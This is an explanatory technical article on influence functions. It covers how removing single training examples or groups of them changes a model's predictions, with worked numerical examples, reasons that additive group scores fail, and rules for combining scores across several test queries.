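# Group influence functions: estimating how sets of training examples jointly affect several test predictions

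## What does an influence score measure?

An influence function estimates how a trained model's predictions would differ if one training example had been left out or given slightly more or less weight. It does this without retraining the model, which would be impractical to repeat for each example in a training set of millions. A group influence function estimates the effect of a set of examples together. Most practical questions are about sets, such as whether a batch of labels is bad or which ten thousand examples out of a million are most useful.

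Writers use "group-wise influence" to refer to a group of training examples, a group of test predictions, or both, so a writer should always say which. The theory starts with one training example and one number to predict. Extending it to a group of training examples takes one more line of algebra.

### Removing one example without retraining

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written $\theta$. For each training example $z_i$, a loss $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on that example. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

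$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)$$

The *gradient* of a loss, $\nabla L$, lists its first derivative with respect to each parameter. At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of the training examples average to zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the average loss further. The individual gradients are usually not zero. Increasing a parameter may lower the loss on one example and raise it on another, and at $\hat\theta$ these effects cancel. If an example with a nonzero gradient is removed, the remaining gradients no longer average to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the parameters that minimize the average loss change.

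How far the parameters move when an example is removed depends on the *Hessian*, $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. Removing a gradient of a given size barely shifts the parameters in a direction where the average loss rises steeply, but shifts them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

The last ingredient is the *target function* $f(\theta)$, the quantity whose change we want to measure. It can be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the loss on one test example or prompt (a *query*) or the average loss on a test set. *Leave-one-out retraining* finds the exact effect of a training example $z$ on the target by removing $z$, retraining to get new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, and computing $f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)$. This takes one training run per example.

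Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid the retraining by treating deletion as a change of weight. Put a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the loss of $z$ and let the best parameters depend on it:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\{R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the model as trained. Every example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$ deletes $z$ and $\varepsilon=+1/n$ adds a second copy. (After a deletion the sum of $n-1$ losses still carries the factor $1/n$, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

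At the minimum of the new objective the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$. By the chain rule the first term contributes $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move. The second contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ and a further piece with a factor of $\varepsilon$, which vanishes at $\varepsilon=0$. Solving for the rate gives the parameter shift per unit of weight:

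$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

One more use of the chain rule carries the shift over to the target, which changes at the rate $-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. To estimate a removal, multiply this rate by $-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

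The right-hand side is the *single-point influence* of $z$ on $f$. The estimate for adding a copy of $z$ is the same number with a minus sign. Both estimates extrapolate linearly from the slope at $\varepsilon=0$ to the full weight of one example. The method assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that $R$ has a single minimum with upward curvature in every direction, so that $H$ has an inverse. Koh and Liang describe their derivation as not fully rigorous and refer readers to statistics textbooks for the proof.

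When the target is a loss, a positive removal score means that the loss would rise without the example, so the example was helping. Helpful examples are usually called proponents and harmful ones opponents (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers should check them before comparing scores. Koh and Liang report the rate for *adding* weight, with the minus sign in front. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, report the score for removal and mention the reversed sign in a footnote.

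The inverse Hessian brings the rest of the training set into the influence score. It gives more weight to a gradient in a direction where moving the parameters does little to raise the loss on the other examples. Some methods leave it out to save computation. Koh and Liang tested the effect of omitting it on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, the score without the inverse Hessian rated every training 7 as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. According to the full score, many of the training 7s were harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

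They also checked the complete formula against retraining. They used a version of the task with all ten digits and 55,000 training images, again with logistic regression. They picked a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest scores for it, then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes.

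### Why the score of a group is a plain sum

Now let $S$ be a set of training examples. The *group effect* is the change in the target after someone removes all of $S$ and retrains. To estimate it, put the same extra weight $\varepsilon$ on every member, so that the objective becomes $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\sum_{z\in S}L(z,\theta)$, and repeat the derivation. Nothing changes except that a sum of gradients stands where there was one:

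$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\;=\;\sum_{z\in S}\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This sum of individual influences is the *additive group influence*. It splits into separate terms because $H$ is computed on the full training set, before any examples are removed, so the same matrix multiplies every member's gradient. Multiplying the sum of the gradients by that matrix gives the same result as multiplying each gradient separately and adding the results. Each member's contribution is therefore the same whether it is removed alone or with other members.

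Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that one can compute each example's influence once and then score any subset by adding its members' influences. They note an exception when the target is the loss on the removed examples themselves. That target changes with the group, so each group needs its own calculation.

Real retraining has no such additivity. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, put the point exactly: the additivity is a consequence of the first-order approximation and not a property of the retraining effect. Once part of a group has gone, the remaining data have a different Hessian. The parameters have moved, so the other members' gradients are different too, and the target may not respond to the move in a straight line. (Each of these has its own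 corrections, which come later.)

### The mean of ten numbers

An example small enough to work by hand shows both the influence estimate and its error. The training set is ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s, and the model's only parameter, $\theta$, is its estimate of their mean. With the loss $L(x,\theta)=\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=2$.

The gradient of each number's loss is $\hat\theta-x$. That is $-8$ for a 10 and $+2$ for a 0, and two times $-8$ plus eight times $2$ is zero, as it has to be at a minimum. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so $H=1$. Let the target be the estimate itself, $f(\theta)=\theta$, whose gradient is also 1. The influence estimate for removing one 10 is then

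$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1\times 1\times(-8)=-0.8$$

To get the true answer, remove the 10 and recompute. The nine remaining numbers add up to 10, their mean is about 1.111, and the change is $-0.889$. The same arithmetic works for other removals:

| Removed | Influence estimate | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one 10 | −0.8 | −0.889 |
| one 0 | +0.2 | +0.222 |
| a 10 and a 0 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
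| both 10s | −1.6 | −2 |

The estimate always has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. The loss is exactly quadratic here and the target is linear, so the whole error comes from the fixed Hessian. Removing one number leaves nine tenths of the original curvature, but the formula still divides by all of it. Dividing $-0.8$ by 0.9 gives the exact change, $-0.889$. With two numbers removed, the divisor is 0.8, and $-1.6/0.8=-2$. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) gives an exact formula of this kind for deleting one observation from a linear regression. It divides by one minus the observation's leverage, which measures how much the observation determines its own fitted value. Each of the ten numbers has leverage 1/10, so the divisor for removing one is 0.9.

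The last row of the table also includes an *interaction*, the part of a group effect that the members' separate effects leave out. Actually removing either 10 alone changes the estimate by $-0.889$, so the two changes sum to $-1.778$, but removing both changes it by $-2$. The interaction is the remaining $-0.222$. Summing leave-one-out scores would miss it even if each score were exact.

The estimates for all ten numbers add up to zero (two times $-0.8$ plus eight times $0.2$), so by this formula deleting the entire data set would change nothing. The same thing happens with any model at its minimum, because the training gradients sum to zero there. This absurd result shows that the score is a slope at the trained model, and that a first-order formula should not be used for such a large change.

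### From robust statistics to machine learning

The method began in statistics. The jackknife, a standard way to judge how variable an estimate is, omits each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate. In a Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Jaeckel (1972) proposed giving the observation slightly less weight instead, and taking the limit as the reduction shrinks to zero. The memorandum gives the derivative of a weighted mean as the observation minus the mean, divided by the total weight. For a 10 among the ten numbers, the derivative is 8, and multiplying it by a weight change of $-1/10$ gives the $-0.8$ above. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how much small disturbances in the data affect it. Cook wanted a practical way to find which observations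 matter in a regression without running a separate regression for each. The data sets in this literature were tiny; Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. In 2017, they made the calculation feasible for models with far more parameters and tried it on neural networks, where its assumptions fail.

### What changes for neural networks

A neural network is rarely at a true minimum when training stops, and its Hessian $H$ may have zero or negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. $H$ has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero. With negative eigenvalues but no zero ones, it can be inverted, but the derivation no longer describes a minimum.

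The usual repair has two parts. The first, *damping*, adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which raises all its eigenvalues. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this amounts to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The second part replaces the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix* $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near $\hat\theta$ and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the average over the training data of $J^\top H_{y}J$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and $H_y$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The common losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues and $G+\lambda I$ is always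 invertible. The influence estimate uses $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$ but is otherwise unchanged, so a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores.

The repair changes what the score measures. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. In networks, the estimates instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a modified training problem anchored to the trained model. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a convolutional network. However, that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they started each retraining from the already trained model, which is an easier comparison than training from scratch.

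The curvature matrix is also large. For a model with $p$ parameters, it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. We can avoid computing the full inverse by computing the vector $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each target and then taking its dot product with every training gradient. Koh and Liang computed this vector with an iterative solver. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) judged that solver too slow for large language models, because it often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start again for every new target.

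Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It builds on K-FAC, a simpler approximation that ignores curvature between different layers of the network. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and a signal passed back from its outputs. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so the layer's block of the curvature matrix factors into two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so about a million weights, the block has about a trillion entries, while the two factors have about a million each. The eigenvalue correction, from *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix and re-estimates the curvature along each of them from data. Damping then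 only requires adding $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue. With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues computed influences for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, at an accuracy similar to that of the iterative solver.

Researchers still use EK-FAC and related methods. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses the damped version of EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because, in their experience, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve results. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a newer method called ASTRA goes back to an iterative solver but uses EK-FAC to speed it up.

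Both of the 2026 language-model studies also divide each score by the length of the training example's (transformed) gradient, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate. This is sensible for ranking single examples, but a rescaled score no longer estimates a change in the target, and a sum of such scores does not estimate a group effect.

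## Why do single-point scores mislead when training examples act together?

Additive group influence assumes that an example's contribution doesn't depend on which other examples are removed with it. This can mislead for four reasons. Removing a large group changes the Hessian, which the formula holds fixed. Near-duplicates carry much the same information, so removing one has little effect but removing all of them has a large one. Complementary examples have an effect together that neither has alone. Members with opposing effects cancel, so a group can score close to zero even though parts of it matter a great deal. These reasons overlap (much of the error from duplicates comes from the change in the Hessian), but a small example can show each one fairly cleanly.

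### Large groups

In the previous section's example of ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s with a mean of 2, the error came from dividing by the curvature of the full data set. This error grows as we remove more numbers. Suppose we remove half the data, both 10s and three of the 0s. The estimated change in the mean is $-1.6+0.6=-1$, but the five remaining numbers are all 0, so the mean falls by 2.

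If $p$ is the fraction removed, the true change in this example is the estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-p}=1+p+p^2+\dots$$

and the influence function keeps only the 1. The estimate itself tends to grow in proportion to $p$, so the first omitted term grows with $p^2$. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive the same scaling for a wider class of models. For one example among 10,000 the omitted term is of order one in a hundred million. For half the data it is of order one quarter.

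Influence estimates can be inaccurate even for a small group, because a single example can supply much of the loss's curvature in some direction. This is common when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, find that influence estimates are least accurate in that regime.

### Two identical points

Take a model that predicts $y=\theta x$ and has two training points, both with $x=1$ and $y=1$. A small penalty discourages large slopes. The objective is

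$$2\cdot\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 0.1\,\theta^2$$

This objective sums over examples instead of averaging, so the influence formula has no $1/n$ factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(\theta-1)+0.1\,\theta=0$, so $\hat\theta=2/2.1\approx0.952$. We use the slope itself as the target.

Retraining without one of the two points gives a slope of $1/1.1\approx0.909$, a change of $-0.043$. Removing both leaves only the penalty, so the slope is 0, a change of $-0.952$.

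The influence estimate uses the gradient of each point's loss, $\hat\theta-1\approx-0.048$, and the Hessian, $1+1+0.1=2.1$. Each point's score is therefore $-0.048/2.1\approx-0.023$. The two scores sum to $-0.045$, but the true effect of removing both points is 21 times larger.

The model fits the point almost perfectly, partly because there are two copies, so each copy's gradient is small. The Hessian also includes both copies. Removing one lowers it from 2.1 to 1.1, and removing both lowers it to 0.1. Dividing the sum of the two gradients, $-0.095$, by 0.1 gives the exact answer, $-0.952$. This calculation is called a *Newton step*. It recomputes the Hessian without the removed group, and it is exact whenever the loss is quadratic and the target is linear.

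Koh and colleagues prove a limit on this error when the removed examples are copies of one point. In models of this type, the Newton step is at most $1+\sigma/\lambda$ times the influence estimate, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature from the data and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Here the limit is $1+2/0.1=21$, and the two duplicates reach it. The ratio of the Newton step to the influence estimate is large when little other data remains in the direction of the removed points.

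With ten copies, removing one moves the slope by about $-0.001$ and removing all ten moves it by $-0.990$, so the summed scores are 101 times too small. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, describe influence functions as splitting the credit evenly among redundant examples. A hundred examples that teach something essential could then all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique. An even split would keep the total constant, but here the summed scores shrink from $-0.045$ for two copies to $-0.010$ for ten.

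### Inaccurate scores and true interactions

Part of the error in the duplicates example has nothing to do with groups. The influence score for one point, $-0.023$, is only about half the exact leave-one-out effect, $-0.043$. Using exact effects would fix that, but their sum would still be 11 times too small. The ten numbers show the same two gaps on a milder scale:

| | Removing both 10s | Removing both duplicates |
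| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of influence scores | −1.6 | −0.045 |
| Sum of exact leave-one-out effects | −1.778 | −0.087 |
| Actual group effect | −2 | −0.952 |

The first two rows differ because of error in the single scores, and better estimates of each leave-one-out effect would close that gap. The last two rows differ because the examples interact, and that gap remains even when every single score is exact. Other scores, such as $-0.476$ for each duplicate, would give the correct sum, but each would then overstate the effect of removing one copy by a factor of 11.

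So comparing single scores with leave-one-out retraining is a poor test of whether their sums are accurate. In the ten-copy case, each score is only about 10% too small.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive both errors exactly for linear regression. The error in a single score is the factor $1/(1-h)$ from Cook's formula, where $h$ is the example's leverage. This factor varies between examples, so it can change their ranking. In a data set they constructed, removing the example with the highest leverage changes the prediction most, but a different example has the highest influence score.

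The interaction depends on the *cross-leverage* of two examples, which measures how much the observed value of one affects the model's fitted value for the other. If it is zero, the exact leave-one-out effects of the pair add up. For $c$ identical examples it equals the leverage, and removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two 10s, with $h=0.1$, the ratio is 2.25, and $2.25\times(-0.889)=-2$. For the two duplicates, with $h=1/2.1$, it is 22. As $h$ approaches $1/c$ the ratio grows without limit.

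Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence functions address only the error in the single scores. The method recomputes the Hessian for each example's removal and adds up the results, which gives $-0.087$ for the duplicates. Rubinstein and Hopkins guarantee that this sum stays close to the Newton step only when examples overlap little, and the two duplicates overlap too much for the guarantee to cover removing both.

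### Examples that need each other

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, illustrate complementary data with a simple case. Suppose a question takes two reasoning steps, and a different group of training examples teaches the fact needed for each step. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if the corresponding group is in the training set and 0 if not. The model answers correctly only if it has seen both groups, so its accuracy is $z_1z_2$. Adding either group alone to an empty training set does nothing, but adding both raises accuracy from 0 to 1, which no fixed pair of scores can reproduce.

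They also measured the error of the best possible additive scores by fitting scores directly to the results of many training runs on different subsets. On a reasoning task with 24 groups, which they had designed to contain strong interactions, the additive fit had a normalized squared error of 0.67, against 0.07 for the best model that allowed interactions. The gap was much smaller when they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music. There, the additive fit explained 58% of the variance in held-out results, and a single interaction model explained 67%.

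In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a large complementary effect in a language model. They instructed the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model never answered in German after fine-tuning on those lists alone, or on only clean lists, which were written for other users without the instruction. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 lists together with 100,000 clean ones made the model answer in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. More of Michael's lists could not replace the clean ones, since fine-tuning on twenty times as many, with no clean lists, gave German answers to at most 4% of these prompts.

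Clarke and colleagues propose explaining this with a penalized regression like the one in the duplicates example, with one feature for the task and one for the name. Michael's lists always contain both, so either feature could account for the German, and the penalty tilts the fit toward the task. Adding the clean lists, which contain the task without the name or the German influence, shifts the association to the name. With the constants they chose for illustration, this raises the predicted strength of the trait from 3% to 76% of its full value. They treat this as a simplified hypothesis, partly because it does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 such lists alone.

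Whether two similar examples are complementary can also depend on their labels. Heo and colleagues use a formula for pairwise interactions to show that two similar examples added to a classifier's training data are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. A similar pair with different labels helps to locate the boundary between the classes.

### Adding and removing overlapping data

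When training points overlap, summing their separate effects overestimates the effect of adding them together and underestimates the effect of removing them together. In the duplicates example, the slope is 0 with no points, 0.909 with one and 0.952 with two. Adding either point to an empty training set raises the slope by 0.909, so the separate effects sum to 1.818, but adding both raises it by only 0.952. The separate effects of removing each point from the full set sum to $-0.087$, but removing both changes the slope by $-0.952$.

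The interaction is $-0.866$ in both directions. For any two examples and any target it equals

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{first only})-f(\text{second only})+f(\text{neither})$$

which does not depend on whether the examples are coming or going. A negative interaction takes away from the increase when the duplicates come in and reinforces the decrease when they go out.

Influence functions also misjudge the effect of adding points. With no training points, the Hessian is just the penalty, 0.1, and each point's gradient is $-1$, so the estimated effect of adding a point is $+10$. For two points it is $+20$, which is 21 times too large, whereas the removal estimate was 21 times too small. Koh and colleagues note that where influence functions underestimate the effect of removing points, they tend to overestimate the effect of adding them.

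With complementary data the errors point the other way. In this table the target is accuracy on one question, and "sum" means the sum of the two groups' exact separate effects:

| | Either group is enough | Both groups are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding both: sum | +2 | 0 |
| Adding both: actual | +1 | +1 |
| Removing both: sum | 0 | −2 |
| Removing both: actual | −1 | −1 |

Someone auditing a trained model can therefore overlook a harmful batch of near-identical examples, because each looks almost harmless on its own. Someone choosing new data may make the opposite mistake and collect near-copies because each looks valuable. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish most influence methods, which look for the examples that are most *necessary* given the rest of the data, from methods for building a small training set, which look for a *sufficient* set. When two examples are duplicates, neither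 is necessary because keeping either one is nearly sufficient.

*GRASP* (2026) shows the diminishing return in a single training step. It derives a lower bound on the gain from a set of examples, equal to the sum of their separate contributions minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of their combined update. Adding a second example with an identical update doubles the sum but quadruples the penalty.

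These signs can change when the target is a curved function, such as a loss. If removing some harmful near-duplicates lowers a test loss, each further removal may help less as the loss approaches its minimum. Heo and colleagues point out that the actual benefit can then be smaller than the sum of the individual benefits, even though the data overlap.

### Groups whose scores cancel

Suppose we remove one 10 and four 0s from the ten numbers. The scores sum to $-0.8+4\times0.2=0$, and the actual change is also 0, because the five remaining numbers still have a mean of 2. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show that parts of the group have large opposing effects. Removing only the 10 lowers the mean by 0.889, and removing only the four 0s raises it by 1.333. If the data had included some 2s, a group of them would also have scored zero, but removing any part of that group would have left the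 mean unchanged.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates these cases, called *Bregman information*. For a single target, it is half the variance of the members' influence scores, where the scores omit the factor $1/n$. It is 8 for the group with one score of 10 and four scores of 0, and 0 for a group whose scores are all 2. It measures the spread of the scores, which their sum leaves out, but it does not by itself bound the error of the sum.

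In a model with more than one parameter, the scores for a group can also sum to zero when removing the group has a large effect. Suppose the model from the duplicates example has a second slope, fitted to plenty of separate data, and the target is the sum of the two slopes. The group contains the two duplicates and a third example whose removal raises the second slope by 0.045, which its score estimates correctly. The three scores sum to zero, but removing the group changes the target by about $-0.907$. Koh and colleagues show that the ratio between the Newton step and the influence estimate has no general limit for test predictions, and they construct groups for which the two have opposite signs.

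Examples can cancel each other even when their separate effects have the same sign. Hu and colleagues construct a regression in which removing either of two examples raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing one of them alone. These two examples have the largest positive leave-one-out effects in the data set, so choosing a pair by those effects would select them.

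## How is the joint effect on several test predictions defined?

The worked examples so far had one target each, but most practical questions involve several. A developer who removes training data wants to know how the removal affects predictions on every question in a test set, and someone choosing data for a chatbot cares about mathematics, code and many other subjects. Adding up effects over predictions is simple and, unlike adding them up over training examples, involves no approximation, but it is hard to decide how much each prediction should count.

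### The influence matrix

Arrange the single-point influences in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each query. The entry for example $i$ and query $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=\frac1n\,\nabla f_j(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

where $f_j$ is the loss on query $j$. As before, a positive entry means that the example helps. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, call a table of this kind an attribution matrix. Theirs has about 288,000 rows and 350 columns and takes up less than 800 megabytes.

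Adding the rows of a group $S$ gives the group's estimated effect on every query. Adding the columns, each multiplied by a weight $w_j$, gives every example's estimated effect on the combined target $F=\sum_j w_jf_j$. Doing both gives the effect of a set of examples on a set of queries:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j w_jA_{ij}=\frac1n\Big(\sum_j w_j\nabla f_j(\hat\theta)\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)\Big)$$

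Averaging the query gradients, as on the right-hand side, gives the same number as averaging the scores, as on the left-hand side. Averaging the gradients takes less computation because it needs one inverse-Hessian calculation instead of one per query, but it gives only the total, not a separate column for each query.

Summing over training examples is a first-order approximation, but summing over queries is exact because $F$ is defined as a weighted sum of individual losses. After any retraining, the change in $F$ is therefore the same weighted sum of the changes in those losses.

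The order of averaging matters once a method rescales the scores. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) chooses fine-tuning data for a language model, given a few examples of the desired skill. It leaves out the inverse Hessian and scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its update and the query gradient, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Suppose two queries have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,10)$ and the training example's gradient is $(1,0)$. The cosines are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Averaging the query gradients first gives $(0.5,5)$, whose cosine with the training gradient is about 0.1, because the query with the larger gradient dominates the average.

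Weights can also be negative. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, choose demonstrations for training robots. They let the trained robot attempt each task and give successful attempts a weight of $+1$ and failed ones $-1$. A demonstration's score is a double sum over its own time steps and those of the attempts, so a demonstration ranks high if it encourages the actions taken in successes and discourages those taken in failures. (A column need not even stand for a prediction. Some studies use a direction inside the model that represents a concept.)

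### Two targets that pull apart

Take the ten numbers again, eight 0s and two 10s with a mean of 2, and add two queries. The first has its target at 0 and the second at 10, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from the model's estimate:

$$f_0(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad f_{10}(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$$

At $\theta=2$ the losses are 2 and 32, and their gradients are $2$ and $-8$. Multiplying these by the earlier estimates of the shift, $-0.8$ for removing a 10 and $+0.2$ for removing a 0, gives an influence matrix with only two distinct rows:

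| Training example | Query at 0 | Query at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each 10 | −1.6 | +6.4 |
| each 0 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

Every number that helps one query harms the other. Suppose we may remove two numbers. The best choice for the query at 0 is to drop both 10s, and the best for the query at 10 is to drop two 0s. These are the actual changes after recomputing the mean:

| Removed | Loss at 0 | Loss at 10 | Average of the two |
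| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both 10s | −2 | +18 | +8 |
| a 10 and a 0 | −1.219 | +6.281 | +2.531 |
| two 0s | +1.125 | −3.875 | −1.375 |
| both 10s and two 0s | −2 | +18 | +8 |

The last row shows the result of finding the best edit for each query separately and then making both. Dropping two 0s alone would have lowered the loss at 10 by 3.875, but making both edits raises it by 18. Once the 10s are gone, dropping the 0s has no effect, because six 0s have the same mean as eight. Scoring the four numbers together on both queries would have exposed the conflict, since the influence estimate for the loss at 10 is $2\times6.4-2\times1.6=+9.6$.

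If we want to lower the average of the two losses as much as possible by removing two numbers, the best choice is two 0s. The average falls by 1.375, but the loss at 0 rises from 2 to 3.125, or by 56%, while the loss at 10 falls by 12%. If we instead want the lowest average percentage change, the best choice is both 10s. Removing them eliminates the loss at 0 and raises the loss at 10 by 56%, an average change of $-22\%$. Both averages give the two queries equal weight, and nothing in the influence calculation favours either average.

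Opposite effects on different queries can also cancel completely in the total. With a weight of 0.8 on the query at 0 and 0.2 on the query at 10, each 10 has a total of $0.8\times(-1.6)+0.2\times6.4=0$, and each 0 also has a total of 0. The total therefore makes every number in the data set look irrelevant, although each has a clear effect on both queries.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, found this kind of conflict when tracing harmful answers to training data. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so data that makes one harmful answer more likely can make another less likely. If someone asks how to get money illegally, for example, data that makes the model more likely to suggest robbing a bank can make it less likely to suggest selling drugs. Some harmful training examples therefore seemed to reduce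 harm when scored against a single answer.

They clustered similar queries and averaged the gradients within each cluster before applying the inverse Hessian. They then used the scores to retrain the model, and rated its answers for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. On new prompts, averaged queries led to less harmful answers than single queries did (0.587 against 0.657). On the original prompts, single queries did slightly better (0.581 against 0.616), though that gap is about as large as the variation between runs. Averaging helped here because the queries had something in common that the developers wanted to change, whereas the queries at 0 and 10 have no such common feature.

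### Rules for combining queries

Anyone who uses the matrix to choose training data has to turn each row of scores into a decision. Researchers have used several rules:

| Rule | How it chooses | What it protects | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | highest average over the queries | the average loss | queries with large scores dominate, and opposite effects cancel |
| Weighted mean | highest average with chosen weights | the queries with the most weight | somebody has to justify the weights, and effects still cancel |
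| Maximum over tasks | highest score on any one task | data that only one task needs | tasks with large scores dominate, and harm to other tasks does not count |
| Round-robin | each query or task in turn takes its best remaining example | an equal number of picks for each | a task with no useful data gets as many picks as the rest, and harm to others does not count |
| Normalised balancing | rescale the columns, then repeatedly pick the example that most exceeds the current selection on some query | queries that the selection serves badly so far | harm to others does not count, and every query is equally important |

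The ten numbers show how these rules can differ. Suppose we may keep only two numbers and train on those. The mean score is $+2.4$ for a 10 and $-0.6$ for a 0, so the mean rule keeps both 10s. The maximum rule does too, because a 10 scores 6.4 on its better query and a 0 only 0.4. The model then estimates 10, and the losses are 50 and 0. In round-robin selection, the query at 0 takes a 0 and the query at 10 takes a 10. The estimate is 5 and both losses are 12.5, which halves the average loss and is the lowest it can be for any estimate. (The mean rule also ignores the overlap between the two 10s.)

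The query at 10 dominates the first two rules because the model is far from that query's target, which makes its gradient four times as large as the other's. In language models, the size of a gradient also depends on factors that have little to do with how far the model is from its target. Xia and colleagues point out that a text's gradient is an average over its tokens (the word-like pieces a model reads), and these averages tend to be larger for short texts. Ranking training examples by raw gradient products therefore favoured short ones and led to markedly worse models, so they switched to cosines.

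Xia and colleagues average the query gradients within each subtask, such as one language in a multilingual test. They then compute the cosine between that average and each training example's update at several points in a short training run. An example's final score is its highest score on any subtask, and the highest-scoring examples become the training set. The rule is meant to keep data that can improve at least one subtask, even if it doesn't help the others. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for duplicates.

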